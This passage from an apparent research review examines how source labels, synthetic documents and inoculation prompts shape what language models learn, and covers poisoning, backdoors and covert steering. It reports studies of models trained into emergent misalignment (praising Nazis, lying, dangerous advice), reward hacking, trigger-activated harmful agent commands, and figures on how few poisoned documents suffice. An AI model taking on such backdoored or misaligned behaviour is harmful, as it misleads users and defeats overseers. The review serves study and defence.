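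It is less clear how deeply the model held these beliefs. When challenged repeatedly, it gave them up more often than models with ordinary SDF did. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, about 90 per cent of answers followed the claim, but at most 20 per cent did so without citing the prompt, so the model was mostly following the tag. The internal activity of the 8-billion-parameter model gave better evidence of belief. When the researchers translated activity in its middle layers into words, terms such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared no more often for a false claim in the tag than for true facts.

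Training only on documents was not enough to confine the model's belief to prompts with the tag. With no tag in the prompt, the model still gave answers in line with false claims at a rate of 0.56, far above the reference level of 0.10. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added ordinary questions with no tag, with an empty tag or with an irrelevant fact in the tag, and trained the model to match the original model's answers. This fits the explanation for DOCTAG given above, since a model seems to need examples of how to behave without a label before the label can limit what it learned.

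With this method, a tag can acquire a strong influence if the model has seen it used with many different claims. Adding documents about the same claims helped much less. With 40 training claims, increasing the number of documents per claim from one to 500 raised the belief rate on new claims only from 0.21 to 0.32. The method doesn't make the model internalise these new claims, because each one is in the prompt when the model answers.

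### Why random tags worked and disclaimers did not

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that meaningless strings could change what a model absorbed, while Slocum and colleagues found that clear English warnings mostly could not. The experiments differ in several ways, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

| | Random tags | Disclaimers and credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training on the label | 2,000 definitions, with 10,000 questions that agreed or disagreed with them | None in the experiment |
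| Text about each new claim | One short line, seen 10 times | 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens |
| Labels within a run | At least two, on different claims | One version on every generated document |
| Main measure | Exact answers to short questions | Judgements of answers to questions and tasks |
| Effect on belief | Small but statistically significant | Little or none, except for egregious claims |

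The difference in training history is probably the most important. The first stage of the random-tag experiment gave the model thousands of chances to learn which tag went with useful definitions. The model knew what the words in the disclaimers meant, but it had not learned from other texts in the fine-tuning run that content after such a warning would be useless for prediction. The result with the facts tag supports this reading, because the tag's influence grew with the number of different claims the model had seen it on.

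This explanation fits the famous institutions less well, since their names appeared many times in the pretraining data. If pretraining teaches models to treat such names as signs of accuracy, the documents that cited them should have implanted claims more strongly. But false stories also cite famous universities, so a name in the text may be a poor guide to accuracy. A web address at the top of a page would be a fairer test, because it identifies the publisher.

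The amount of text could also hide a real effect. If a disclaimer cut each document's effective weight to a fifth, 40,000 documents with the disclaimer would teach the model roughly as much as 8,000 without it. That is close to the 10,000 documents that already produced high belief in the more plausible claims on direct questions, so the reduction would hardly show. It would show for egregious claims, where every additional document still increased belief, and disclaimers did reduce belief in those claims. Alternatively, a warning may have more effect when what the model has already learned counts strongly against the claim.

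This argument is weaker for the credibility test, which also used a harder measure that compared full accounts of the true and false worlds. Belief on that measure kept rising with more documents, and changing the names still made no difference.

The two experiments also differ in how small an effect they could detect. In the final version of their experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared about 320 new aliases for each tag and repeated the comparison 20 times, so they could detect a small gap. Slocum and colleagues had at most 24 claims, and belief varied widely from claim to claim, so they might have missed a gap as small as the one between the random tags. Batch size is unlikely to explain the conflict, because Slocum and colleagues typically used batches of 8 and the tag effect mostly became stronger as batches shrank.

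### An experiment that could separate these explanations

A combined experiment would give disclaimers the same training history as the random tags, then vary the amount of text. It could have three steps:

1. Train a model on documents about several thousand invented claims, along with questions and answers. One label marks documents that agree with the answers, and another marks documents that contradict them. Some models get random strings as labels and others get plain statements that a document is accurate or false. For comparison, train further models with the same labels assigned at random, so that the labels carry no information.
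2. Train each model on documents about new claims, with both labels present in the same run but on different claims. Vary the number of documents per claim from one to 40,000. Then repeat the run with the labels exchanged and the text unchanged.
3. Remove the labels and test the model with short factual questions and with all three parts of belief depth.

Sutradhar and Roger have already built much of the material, including a bank of about 10,000 false claims, each with a matching true one.

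If the labels' effect depends on training history, they should change belief only in models for which they were informative in the first step, and in those models a random string should work about as well as an English sentence. If the amount of text hid the disclaimers' effect, plain-English labels should work even without that history when there are few documents, and this effect should disappear as documents accumulate. If the results depend on how belief was measured, the labels should change answers to short factual questions but not estimates, performance on tasks, or answers given under challenge.

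The result with many documents per claim matters most for steering, because the effect of informative labels might disappear when thousands of pages repeat the same claim, even if the labels work on single lines. In that case, a developer could use labels to weaken a rare falsehood but would have to remove or outnumber the documents that repeat a common one.

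## Prompts added during training to keep a trait from being learned

Slocum and colleagues kept a model from believing false claims by training it under a prompt that told it to pretend they were true, then removing the prompt. A similar method works on behaviour. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards, so that the trait shows less. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate it with short maths problems whose answers are all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish:

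1. The developer picks out the unwanted trait, which is answering in Spanish.
2. The training examples stay as they are, Spanish included.
3. The developer puts the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." before every example and fine-tunes the model as usual.
4. After training, the developer removes the prompt.

After training with a prompt about Spanish, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, almost never answered ordinary English questions in Spanish, but it often used capitals. After training with a prompt about capitals, it answered in Spanish without capitals. No training example had shown English in capitals or Spanish without them.

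The prompt can also be added to only part of the data. When half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, the fine-tuned model answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. Adding the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish half made the model reliably answer in French.

### From insecure code to general malice

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated situations. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned a model to write code with security holes without mentioning them. The model also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

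Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code, with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." before every example. They then removed the prompt and asked the model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. Another model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and answers scoring below 50 counted as misaligned. Over three training runs, close to 0 per cent of the answers were misaligned, a much smaller share than for models trained without the prompt.

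The inoculated model still wrote insecure code when asked to program, which the team suggests is because the prompt described malice and not the coding habit. The same prompt also reduced emergent misalignment from two other data sets, one of a model cheating on tasks and one of harmless answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

The prompt had to describe the behaviour. One that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a nearly identical prompt that mentioned only code did not, and neither did a random trigger string with no training history.

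### How an instruction explains a trait away

If the instruction already makes the unwanted behaviour likely, training has less left to teach. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, turn this idea into a formula. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response y to request x before this training. An instruction s changes the log-probability of that response by

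A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, s) − log π₀(y | x)

This is large for responses that show the trait and near zero for responses the instruction does not affect. Let q(y | x) be the probability of the response under the behaviour that the training data favour. The reward that the data imply for the response is then

r(x, y) = β log [q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. Both this reward and the next one leave out a term that is the same for every response to x. With the instruction present, the original model's probabilities are π₀(y | x, s), and the reward becomes

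r′(x, y) = β log [q(y | x) / π₀(y | x, s)] = r(x, y) − βA(x, y)

Suppose a malicious response has a probability of 0.1 in the training data (the numbers here are invented). The original model gives it a probability of 0.001 without an instruction to be malicious and 0.05 with one. If β = 1, the reward is log 100, or 4.6, without the instruction and log 2, or 0.7, with it. With the instruction, training only has to double the response's probability, rather than raise it a hundredfold. The instruction doesn't make the model more likely to use capital letters, so the full training signal for capitals would remain.

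The formula gives the signal that remains while the instruction is present. It doesn't determine how the resulting change carries over to prompts without the instruction, where most of the method's failures occur. The formula applies to training against a reward, whereas Tan and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning and gave a similar explanation in words. It also assumes that traits are statistically independent, which is often untrue.

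Bhalla and colleagues got mixed results from inoculation prompting. It reduced traits such as overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins, which they had added to 5 per cent of the training data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tried using it to stop a public data set from weakening a model's refusals of harmful requests, but dropped it because they "could not get consistent (and often any) improvements".

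### What the loss and the gradients showed

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested the explanation by measuring the training signal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on openly malicious answers and compared inoculation prompting with preventative steering. Preventative steering adds a trait-producing vector to the model's internal activity during training and removes it afterwards. The vector is the average activity on malicious answers minus the average on their opposites.

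Before training, they measured the loss on the malicious answers. They also measured the cosine between the malice vector and the direction in which the gradient would push the model's internal activity. A positive cosine means training pushes towards malice. After training, another model scored the answers for malice from 0 to 100.

| Training condition | Loss | Cosine with the malice vector | Malice after training |
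|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.703 | 0.0122 | 91.7 |
| Inoculation prompts | 3.358 | 0.0023 | 31.6 |
| Preventative steering | 3.968 | −0.0214 | 33.3 |

The inoculation figures come from sampling among three prompts. A single fixed prompt protected the model almost completely. Neutral prompts raised the loss to 3.831 and left about 95 per cent of the malice in place. These results fit the explaining-away account, because the prompts that protected the model were the ones that made the malicious text easier to predict.

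The steering result fits less well, because steering protected the model about as much as the three prompts did while making the text harder to predict. A lower loss is therefore not necessary for every defence of this kind. The change in gradient direction does not explain inoculation either. Inoculation worked just as well when Grant and colleagues removed the part of the gradient along the malice vector throughout a shorter training run, with malice at 1.1 compared with 1.2. Removing that part without any defence barely reduced malice, from 90.0 to 89.6. The direction can still matter, since forcing the gradient to oppose malice at every step kept the score at 0.5.

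The two measurements are mathematically related. As steering gets stronger, the loss reaches its minimum where the total push along the steering vector changes from positive to negative. The paper suggests that the loss summarises the size of the model's errors, while the gradient gives their direction. This makes the two accounts compatible, but it does not establish which changes in the errors make inoculation work.

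Slocum and colleagues' result is similarly ambiguous, since the instruction to pretend might have worked by giving the model a role or by making its answers predictable. The failure of neutral prompts shows that a distinctive context is generally not enough, but context does play some part. When the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training, most of the malice that remained after inoculation disappeared, and several prompts unrelated to malice also reduced it.

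### "You are Bob"

An instruction to speak Spanish gets its meaning from pretraining. Tan and colleagues also tested whether training could turn a prompt that doesn't mention the trait into an inoculation prompt. This test comes closest to using an arbitrary learned tag. In the first stage, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in capitals after "You are Alice.", in Spanish after "You are Bob." and in ordinary English after "You are a helpful assistant."

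In the second stage, every answer was in capitalised Spanish, and one of the two names came before every example. If the model had learned to expect Spanish from Bob, his name should keep it from learning Spanish as a general habit but still let it learn capitals. Alice's name should do the reverse. The team checked this under a neutral prompt by tracking the probabilities of ten one-word answers, such as "WATER" and "Agua".

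Bob's name worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. Alice's name also worked in the expected direction, but much more weakly than a direct instruction to use capitals. The average log-probability of the uncapitalised Spanish answers levelled off at about −5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7 per cent. The model had learned both names in the same way in the first stage, so the difference is hard to explain.

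A second version worked better. The team first trained the model to speak German as Alice and Spanish as Bob, then trained it on German answers alone. When "You are a helpful assistant." preceded these answers, the model started speaking German as Bob too. When either "You are Alice." or "You always speak German." preceded them, it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. When the team skipped the first stage, "You are Alice." no longer worked.

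They conclude that some inoculation prompts work only because of associations from earlier training. This is plausible, but skipping the first stage removed Bob's link to Spanish as well as Alice's link to German. A cleaner control would keep the first stage and then put a name absent from that stage, such as "You are Carol.", before the German answers. If the Carol prompt didn't work but the Alice prompt did, the likely cause would be Alice's learned association with German.

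Earlier training gave these names an influence on later learning, as it did the random tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment. But each name stood for a single visible behaviour and so worked much like an instruction, whereas a source tag has to indicate the accuracy of many different claims. A name also reduced what the model learned from answers it made easier to predict, while the reliable tag led to more learning than the unreliable one. The training losses under the two tags were nearly identical, so explaining away can't easily account for the tag effect.

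*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) extended this idea using a new token with no prior meaning. The researchers first trained a model on documents about AI systems that may behave unsafely when the token is present but otherwise behave well. They then fine-tuned the model on unsafe behaviour, aiming to confine that behaviour to prompts containing the token. However, prompts resembling those used in fine-tuning increased misalignment even without the token. Ordinary inoculation prompting left less of the narrow bad behaviour and about as much emergent misalignment, so the learned token had no clear advantage over plain words.

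### When the trait comes back

The exact wording of an inoculation prompt matters more than its meaning would suggest. In Tan and colleagues' insecure-code tests, "You are malicious." reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero, but "You are evil." was much less effective. In another experiment, a model learned a preference for owls from lists of random numbers written by an owl-loving model. A prompt about hating owls prevented this but one about loving birds did not, so the word "owls" seemed to matter more here than the attitude expressed.

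An inoculation prompt can sometimes work without naming the exact cause of the unwanted behaviour. The team trained a model to be misaligned only when a secret trigger string appeared in the user's message. A prompt that described a malicious assistant set off by "an unusual token" greatly weakened the trigger's effect. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger weakened it much less.

The inoculated trait is also easy to bring back. The insecure-code model behaved well with no system prompt or with one describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. But the system prompts "You are evil.", "You write insecure code." and even "You write secure code." each brought out misaligned answers. The last prompt describes the opposite of what the training data showed, so the model can't simply have been following it.

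Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness with three sets of training data, including obvious lies and answers in the persona of Hitler. The inoculated models passed the standard tests, but harmless system prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could trigger broad misalignment. This happened less when the team trained a model on its own outputs or included written reasoning in the training data, but neither change eliminated it.

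According to the same paper, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for production models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its results, which can teach it reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored. Inoculation only partly protects against this, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

Inoculation can also weaken wanted traits. Grant and colleagues rewrote their malicious answers in capital letters, as a harmless trait the model should still learn. Capitals made up 99.4 per cent of the letters in the model's later answers without a defence, and 54.8 per cent with three inoculation prompts against malice. The single prompt that almost eliminated malice also blocked the capitals. The explaining-away formula would not predict this if the two traits were independent, since asking for malice shouldn't make capitals more likely.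 When every example shows both traits under the same prompt, the model may associate both with that prompt.

### Varying the prompts to narrow the triggers

Plain inoculation puts the same prompt before every example, so no example shows how the model should behave without the prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) presents stratified inoculation prompting, which includes such examples. The method is for data in which most examples show both a wanted and an unwanted trait but a few show only the wanted one.

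The clean examples get varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait. Some describe a general assistant, some state unrelated facts such as how long honey keeps, some ask for the opposite behaviour, and some explicitly reject the inoculation prompt. All other examples keep the inoculation prompt. In the main tests, 5 per cent of the examples were clean, and the team repeated them until they made up 25 per cent of the training set.

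The team tested this on six pairs of traits, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Leakage in the table is the average score for the unwanted trait, from 0 to 100, across six kinds of prompt that do not request that trait. For the three kinds of harmful advice, they also measured emergent misalignment with 48 unrelated questions.

| Unwanted trait | Leakage, plain | Leakage, stratified | Misaligned answers, plain | Misaligned answers, stratified |
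|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering agreement | 50.7 | 25.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| All capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 28.5% | 12.6% |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 29.3% | 10.6% |

The model also learned the wanted traits better in most setups. When it was meant to learn French without capitals, its score for French was 71.2, compared with 52.9 under plain inoculation. The exception was the financial setup, where the score for the wanted technical vocabulary fell from 87.9 to 80.1.

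Repeating the clean examples accounts for only part of the gain. When the same examples were repeated just as often but every example had the inoculation prompt, leakage was higher and the models kept less of the wanted traits. This agrees with the results on DOCTAG and the "facts" tag, which also depended on training examples without the label.

A simpler alternative is to discard the mixed examples and train repeatedly on the clean 5 per cent. This leaked less on average than stratified inoculation, but the models kept somewhat less of the wanted traits. It also damaged the financial model, which produced 287 unusable answers out of 600. The mixed examples were therefore still worth having, because stratified inoculation offered a better compromise between limiting leakage and keeping the model useful.

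Its success also depends on sorting the data correctly. Leakage rose substantially when the team put examples with the unwanted trait into the clean group. Inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm to suppression, so inoculation is the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example. The team constructed the clean and mixed answers for these tests. Sorting real data would be harder, because several unwanted traits may overlap.

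### A trait that depends on the prompt

Stratified inoculation narrows the range of prompts that bring out a trait, but the model can still produce it. In the French setup, the model still scored 90.6 for capitals when given the inoculation prompt. Two extensions by Dymkiewicz and colleagues restrict access to the trait without removing it. The first lowered such scores by adding the inoculation prompt to some clean examples too. The second trained models to show the trait mainly when the inoculation prompt included a particular password, which a developer could then remove from users' messages.

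Training on bad examples can make a trait depend on context even without an inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on a mix of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3 per cent when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string. That format resembled the coding examples and had become a cue for misbehaviour.

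Some of these cues can't work just by asking for bad behaviour. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on insecure code caused no broad misalignment if users in the training examples asked for the code for teaching purposes. Tan and colleagues gave a model trained this way the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", and it sometimes gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The original model gave none under the same prompt, so the fine-tuning must have taught the behaviour.

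Inoculation also reduced, but did not prevent, the change in the model's internal activity. After training on malicious answers, the activity of Grant and colleagues' undefended model had moved 5.7 units along the malice vector. The inoculated model's activity, measured without its prompt, had moved 2.2 units in the same direction.

An inoculation prompt therefore mainly controls the conditions under which a trait appears, and has less effect on whether the model learns it. That can still be useful if those conditions are rare and the developer knows them. But they may not be rare, since a careful programmer might well use a prompt like "You write secure code."

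## What someone who controls the labels could do

A developer writes an inoculation prompt and can remove it later, but source labels usually depend on more people. A site owner controls a web address, a rating service may supply quality scores, and strangers may write some of the text that carries either label. What a person could do with a label depends on whether they control which texts carry it, the earlier data that teach the model what it means, or the content published under it once the model treats it as reliable.

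| What the person controls | Who may hold this control | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which texts get a trusted label | Developer, data supplier, rating service | The labels themselves, or the program that assigns them |
| The data that teach what a label means | Developer, data supplier, and to some extent anyone whose pages confirm or contradict the source | Enough training text on the subjects the source covers |
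| The content under a trusted label | Site owner, editors, sometimes outside writers | Permission or opportunity to publish on the site |

The best evidence on assigning labels is the random-tag experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which the tag alone changed how much the model used a new definition. The effect was small, and research on pretraining labels has mostly measured learning speed and steerable output rather than belief. A rating service's influence is more certain when a developer filters by its scores, because the model then never sees the low-scoring pages.

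Someone can change what a label means without access to the source's own pages. In the TechNews experiment by Berglund and colleagues, the model learned which source to follow from descriptions that had no source attached. Whoever wrote those descriptions could presumably have made BusinessNews the trusted source without changing anything either source published. On the web, everyone who writes about a source's subjects has some of this control. A developer can gain much more of it by adding a vetted set of texts to the training data.

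The "facts" tag built by Sutradhar and Roger shows how closely a developer can shape a label's meaning. They included documents with true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. All three learning rates they tested made the model follow false facts in the tag, but the two higher rates also made it believe those facts when the tag was absent. Outsiders can't see these training choices. However, this evidence is about a label in the prompt, and a label that changes what a model absorbs in training may be harder to shape.

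Publishing under a trusted label requires no access to the training process. The owner of a site with a long record of accuracy can publish a false statement there, and so can anyone who takes over the site. The random-tag experiment suggests that this could work. When 95 per cent of the definitions carrying a tag were true, the model absorbed the false ones as well. Nobody has repeated that test with real web addresses.

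### A source that is accurate wherever anyone can check

Suppose a newsletter reports on the companies in one industry. Its sales and staff figures match public records that are also in the training data. It then states that one company has been faking its safety tests, and no other training text confirms or denies this. Would a model absorb the accusation more strongly than if it had come from an unknown site?

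The newsletter can appear more accurate than it is. Suppose it publishes 1,000 statements. The 900 that other texts cover are all true, and the 100 that no other text covers are all false. Its real accuracy is 90 per cent, but its record in the training data is perfect because nothing there conflicts with the false statements.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model learns that the newsletter agrees with other texts | Shown in training, with invented sources and random tags |
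| The model favours the newsletter's new claims of the same kind | Shown in training, though the effect on internalisation was small |
| The model extends this trust to a different kind of claim | Shown only with the source's record in the prompt |
| The model acts on the accusation in other tasks | Inferred |
| All this happens in ordinary pretraining and survives later training | Inferred |

The test claims in the training experiments were unchecked only in that the training data contained nothing else about them. Otherwise they were just like the checked claims, each about another alias or chatbot, whereas an accusation of fraud is a different kind of statement from a sales figure. The comparison with an unknown site is also somewhat doubtful, because in two-stage training a never-seen tag did better than the reliable one on direct questions.

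Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested whether this extends to other kinds of claim. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a 20-week log of river forecasts from an invented village. One villager had been right 18 times and another 10 times, which is no better than guessing. The models then rated how likely explanations of other local events were to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, a villager might blame a summer fever on goat pens or on the spirits of a burial ground. The log was not enough to determine which explanation was right.

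In five of the models, natural explanations scored 18 to 30 points higher when the accurate forecaster endorsed them than when the other villager did. For explanations involving spirits, the difference was at most 6 points. Llama 3.3 70B used the record for new river forecasts but hardly at all for other claims. Part of the gap might arise because the models rated spirits as almost impossible to begin with. When the prompt described a village where spirits exist, the gap closed in Qwen3.5-27B but remained in the other four models that had shown it.

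So a good record can make claims that nobody can check more credible, but how much it helps depends on the subject and the model. The newsletter's accurate sales figures might support its accusation about safety tests but do little for a claim about religion. How a source explains its success also matters. When the accurate forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, the advantage on natural explanations shrank by about 5 to 18 points, although the log was the same. These results are evidence of how models use a record they can see, and training might not have the same effect.

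In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) give a reason why trust might also spread through training. They propose that models group truthful sources together by shared features, such as a formal style. They fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others that were factually unrelated. Human judges rated 58 per cent of its answers as truthful, up from 32 per cent before fine-tuning. Training on false answers instead lowered the share to 7 per cent.

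Some of this gain may come from superficial patterns, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of common misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, which is within the margin of error. The experiment also measured how truthfully a model answers, not how much it absorbs from later texts. If models group sources in this way, though, the operator of a new site might gain some of a model's trust just by writing like a reliable source.

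Even a model that has learned the accusation may not act on it. In another of their 2023 experiments, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on descriptions of how invented chatbots behave, then tested whether it would behave that way when given a chatbot's name. Repeating one sentence about each chatbot 300 times gave at most 6 per cent accuracy, compared with 2 per cent without this training. Training on many paraphrases raised accuracy to 17 per cent. GPT-3 was much better at recalling the descriptions than at acting on them. A newsletter that made its accusation only once would therefore probably have little effect on what a model does.

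### The case for teaching models which sources to trust

Language models are poor at distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models changed their answers after reading claims from sources of different reliability. The size of the change was almost unrelated to the source's reliability (a correlation of 0.03) and slightly more related to its popularity (0.07). When a model changed a wrong answer, the new answer was more likely to be further from the truth than closer to it.

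In the same research, when the models first rated each source, the changes in their answers followed those ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.46) but the sources' real reliability poorly (0.09). Much of the problem was therefore that the models misjudged the sources. Training on sources whose statements a developer has checked might correct this.

Instructions in the prompt are not a good substitute. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise two sources and ignore the unreliable one, and no model consistently ignored it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the prompt stated that a predictor was right 0 per cent of the time and then gave its prediction. That should have ruled out the predicted answer, but both models tested moved towards it.

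Learned data-weighting could also let a small amount of fact-checking affect how a model learns from much more text. No developer can check trillions of tokens, but one could check a few thousand statements from each major source. If the model learned from these which sources are accurate, it would apply that to everything else those sources publish. Unlike filtering out a poor source, learning to discount it could also let the model keep learning from its accurate pages while absorbing fewer of its false claims.

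Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a similar use against bias, fine-tuning a model on unbiased data presented as a reliable source. Suppose older medical texts describe a disease mainly as it appears in men. A smaller set of vetted case reports that covers women properly might outweigh them if it carried a trusted label. They add that this works only to the extent that developers can produce unbiased data.

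Trusted labels might also help update a model's knowledge. When a law changes, pages about the old version may outnumber pages about the new one for years. Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents to implant a single claim. A label that has reliably marked up-to-date information might reduce that number, but no experiment has tested this. Sutradhar and Roger's tag was weakest on events after the model's original training data ended, because the model tended to cite the prompt as its source instead of presenting the event as background knowledge. Putting recent facts under a tag in the prompt therefore seems a poor substitute for training on them.

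### Steering out of public sight

The main objection is that a developer, or one employee with access to the training data, could use the same method to shape what a model tells millions of people without their knowledge. The label would not appear in users' conversations, and the training documents would not need to look suspicious, since most of them could be accurate. The subjects could include the developer's own conduct, a rival's products or a disputed election. Users might notice a model's refusal to discuss these subjects more easily than a one-sided account that it has internalised.

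*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden allegiances in AI systems, describes a more extreme danger, a model with a sophisticated secret loyalty that would scheme to advance someone's interests in many situations without needing a trigger. The report calls this the most severe long-term threat of its kind. Its assessment in June 2026 was that models could not yet scheme this way but might soon be able to. It also doubts that outsiders could create such a loyalty by poisoning pretraining data, because this may require more precise changes than that method allows. An insider who can edit the smaller training sets used later would have less difficulty. Instilling slanted beliefs would be easier than instilling a secret loyalty, because the model would need no hidden goal.

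Developers already have this power, because they choose what to filter out and what to repeat, and they write the fine-tuning data. With present methods, a developer who wanted a model to believe something false would have little reason to rely on source labels. Implanting the claim with generated documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, takes few resources and has had a much stronger effect than any learned tag so far. Labels may become a more attractive method in the future, because a colleague is less likely to notice a few false statements in a mostly accurate collection than thousands of documents repeating one falsehood.

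Another reply is that failing to weight data by reliability isn't neutral, because a model's beliefs then depend more on how often people repeat a claim, which favours whoever publishes most. Someone has to decide what counts as reliable, and a developer is at least an identifiable legal entity. But that isn't enough to make the developer accountable if nobody outside the company can see the labels.

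The objection therefore applies most strongly when the labelling rules are secret. A developer could publish its rules and let outside researchers test their effect, while keeping nearly all the benefits described above. This would work best for claims that outsiders can check. But learned trust matters most for claims that nobody can check, where nobody can tell whether the developer has made the model more accurate or only more likely to follow a chosen source.

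### What outsiders can already do

People outside a company can influence a model by placing text where its developers will collect it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that strangers add to other people's web pages, such as comments, would reach a training set. They ran the tests on copies of crawled pages and posted nothing on live sites. The text has to pass three stages, each of which someone else controls: the site owner must allow it, the crawler or data supplier must keep it, and the developer's filters must let the page through. The estimate multiplies the three probabilities:

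0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13 per cent of attempts would succeed. Any one attempt is therefore unlikely to work, but 0.13 per cent of all crawled documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the training collection studied. The figure comes from one openly published filtering process, and other developers' filters may be stricter.

Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. When such text made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company on 71.5 per cent of test questions, up from 52.5 per cent. After ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to act as an assistant, this fell to 54.0 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for a model without the added text. More of the effect survived in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters.

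An attack may need only a few hundred poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave them a backdoor, which made them produce gibberish only after a particular trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

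Producing gibberish after a trigger is a much simpler change than believing a false claim, so the figure of 250 may not apply to beliefs. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic later training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether the effects of poisoning survive later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the trigger led to a harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The figure was 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion. With a different, rarer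 trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5 per cent. Documents that stated the false rule as a fact worked much better than examples of the behaviour. The researchers suggest this is because later training taught the model new habits without correcting the belief.

Poisoning therefore had less effect on larger models in Graf and colleagues' experiment and more effect on them in this one. The trigger may explain the difference. Instruction tuning trains a model to answer ordinary questions, including comparisons of companies, but clean data contain no examples of how to respond to a secret trigger. If this explanation is right, outsiders can more easily plant a narrow reaction that nobody tests for than a general belief that affects everyday answers. But the two experiments also used different documents and training methods, and neither used a model nearly as large as the leading ones.

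None of these attacks depends on the model having learned to trust a source, and the poisoned documents carried no trusted label. With such trust, an attack could need fewer documents. If a trusted label gave each document five times the effective weight, then by the first-order approximation 50 documents might have the effect of 250. The factor of five is hypothetical, and no one has measured how a learned label changes the number of documents an attack needs.

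A trusted label could also cover text that the trusted source did not write. If a developer labels pages by web address, a stranger's comment under a newspaper article gets the same label as the article. Hu and colleagues mention preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight as possible defences. These measures would make it harder to poison a model from an unknown site, but they would also make a comment on a respected site more useful to an attacker, unless the label covers only what the site's own writers published.

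## How a model could come to trust a misleading source by accident

A model could learn to favour a misleading source even if nobody manipulates its labels or plants false pages. Training lowers the loss on text, and a source helps if its statements predict other texts. Accurate sources often predict other texts well because many writers describe the same world. But a false story that many people repeat in the same form also predicts a lot of text.

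Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured how far training by itself favours correct answers. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one, then calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model gave to it and to every false solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 per cent.

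When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution in 59.0 per cent of pairs. When every error followed the same false rule, the figure was 48.8 per cent, or 49.3 per cent among solutions of equal length. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters also showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule. Consistency doesn't always remove the preference for the truth, however, as the figure was 55.6 per cent against one false rule of a different kind. Frequency mattered a great deal. When consistent false solutions outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the model favoured the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs, and at four to one, in 90 per cent.

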